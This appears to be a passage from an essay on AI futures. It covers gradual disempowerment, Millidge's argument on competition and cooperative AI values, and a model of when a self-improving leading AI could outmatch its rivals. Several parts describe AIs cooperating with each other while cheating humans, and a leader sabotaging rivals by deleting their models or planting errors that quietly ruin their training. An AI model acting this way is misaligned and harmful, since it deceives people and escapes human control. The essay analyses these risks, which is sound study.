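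The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people remain rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In an invented example of how the first could lead to the second, people's total income grows by 2 percent a year while the whole economy, which at first consists entirely of that income, grows by 10 percent. After 50 years, people have 2.7 times their original income but only about 2 percent of the economy. If goods are getting cheaper, they may live very well. But if the price of land rises as fast as the economy grows, their income will buy only about 2 percent as much land as before. A falling share therefore hurts people most when they need things in fixed supply.

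This argument doesn't require any AI to have a final goal, so it could apply to systems much like today's. But it depends on AI continuing to improve while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Progress could be interrupted if, for instance, people who had lost their incomes stopped buying the products that fund AI development. It could still continue if AI companies found enough customers among other AI companies, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that ends up working almost entirely for AIs.

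### Can competition produce good values?

In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the published version of his December 2025 talk, Millidge (2026) asks how human values might survive the relentless competition described in *Meditations on Moloch*.

Millidge answers with the example of plankton, which compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. He attributes this partly to limited energy, which prevents an organism from being best at everything, and partly to each new species creating opportunities for others. Variety alone isn't worth much, because a universe divided between paperclips, staples and thumbtacks would be no better for people than one that contained only paperclips.

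The more important part of his argument concerns cooperation. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, so competition can favour affection and kindness, along with anger at those who cheat. Millidge thinks human values largely came about in this way, and that AIs might develop something similar under the right conditions. He has doubts about whether they would meet several of these conditions:

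| Condition that favours cooperative values | Would AIs meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain any one of them | Perhaps not, if one AI gets far ahead |
| Agents gain by dealing with each other | Less so if each AI has a single goal, such as paperclips or staples |
| Cheating is possible, but others can prevent or punish it | AIs that read each other's minds might make cheating impossible, so values that guard against it would disappear |
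| Agents meet repeatedly and remember what others did | Probably better than humans do |
| Agents communicate well | Probably better, since AIs could exchange their internal states directly |
| Agents can't calculate the best action every time, so they rely on rules such as "don't steal" | Perhaps not, if they can work out exactly when stealing pays |

AIs may also be able to merge, which would change what cooperation means, because there might no longer be separate agents to cooperate.

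A simple game shows why equal power and repeated dealings matter. Suppose two AIs get 3 units each whenever both cooperate and 1 each when both cheat. An AI that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5 that round, but the partner never cooperates with it again. Cheating gains 2 units now and loses 2 in every later round. On average, cheating brings no net gain if each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another.

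But if one player is so strong that it can still get 2.9 units a round after its partner stops cooperating, it loses only 0.1 units in each later round by cheating now. It therefore does better to cheat unless the chance of another round is above 95 percent. So the AIs could be honest with each other and still cheat humans whenever it suited them.

It also matters whether an AI values cooperation or only uses it. One commenter on Millidge's talk argues that people easily drop habits they keep only because they are useful. Someone who has walked the same way for decades will change their walk immediately when they put on high heels. Likewise, an AI that was friendly only because it helped it get what it wanted would stop being friendly once it no longer helped. If it wanted only paperclips, it might concede something to its partners, but it would still want only paperclips. Another commenter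 compares such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world containing only corporations would be dead.

Millidge largely accepts these points. He replies that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that the cooperation he expects need not include humans or match what people consider good. I think his argument still counts somewhat against the claim that competition must destroy all cooperation, but it offers people little reassurance.

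Kulveit and colleagues suggest why competition between cultures was better for humans in the past. An ideology that badly harmed its believers tended to disappear, because their community lost out to others. If AIs can spread an ideology without any human believers, it can survive however much it harms people.

Competition might still make single-minded maximisers less common, because AIs that spend less time checking their successors could outgrow them. The AIs that replaced them might have more varied goals and create some things that people would find worthwhile. However, an AI designed to serve people faithfully forever would have to spend time checking its successors, just as a paperclip maximiser would, so the competition that made a universe of paperclips less likely would also make it harder for people to keep control.

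### Which scenario do present facts favour?

Today's AIs are still weaker than humanity combined. To judge what might come next, we can look at how long one company's model stays ahead of the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

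Models that trail the leader aren't far behind either. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on the index. It also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the open models' gap looks larger in points than in months.

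These short leads make a future with several close peers more likely, unless a leader can suddenly pull away. In most stories about a runaway leader, an AI improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself again. Millidge argues that this produces a decisive lead only if the AI's capability doubles in much less time than its rivals need to catch up.

We can make this more precise. Suppose capability doubles every $T$ weeks, and $n$ equal rivals go through the same process $L$ weeks behind the leader. The leader is then $2^{L/T}$ times as capable as each of them, and it outmatches all of them combined, if their capabilities add up, when

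$$2^{L/T} > n$$

With a seven-week lead and a doubling time of six months, the leader is only 1.2 times as capable as each rival, so any two of them together could outmatch it. If capability doubles every week, the leader is 128 times as capable as each rival and could outmatch a hundred of them at once. With only three rivals, capability would need to double only about once a month for the leader to outmatch them all together.

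Millidge doubts that doubling would be this fast. Training a successor now commonly takes three to six months, and an AI would also have to wait for people to build chips and power plants. He also thinks the evidence points weakly towards diminishing returns. For example, developers have to double the resources they put into training each time they want the same reduction in a model's errors. With strongly diminishing returns, the followers would close the gap in relative terms even if they always stayed seven weeks behind.

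He admits he may be relying too much on how AI companies work today. An AI might learn new skills on the job, as people do, without anyone having to train a successor. Epoch AI found little evidence of this in July 2026, when it had models play a complex board game repeatedly. But an AI could also improve the software around it much faster than anyone could retrain the model.

A leader could also hold its rivals back. Millidge thinks that if rivals are only months behind, the leader wouldn't have time to gain enough money or political power to do this, but that a cyberattack might be quick enough. The leader could delete a rival's models, or plant small errors that ruined their training without anyone noticing. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That is more than three and a half times the monthly record before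 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws by itself. This shows how useful AI could be to an attacker, but it also helps defenders, because organisations usually disclose vulnerabilities so that people can fix them. Millidge thinks cybersecurity generally favours defence, though he suspects that a superintelligence would be very good at attacking.

It is even harder to predict whether close peers would be bound by an agreement. But if developers can't yet rely on each other's precautions, as OpenAI has complained, we have little reason to assume their AIs would start with an enforceable treaty.

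All of these figures measure models, and a company can lead on benchmarks without any AI agent leading in power. The model with the highest score doesn't own the computers it runs on, and its developer can replace it. A slightly worse model might have far more influence if its company could run ten times as many copies. If those copies shared a final goal, they might act as one very powerful agent. If each copy served a different customer instead, even a company with a large lead might have created thousands of competing agents.
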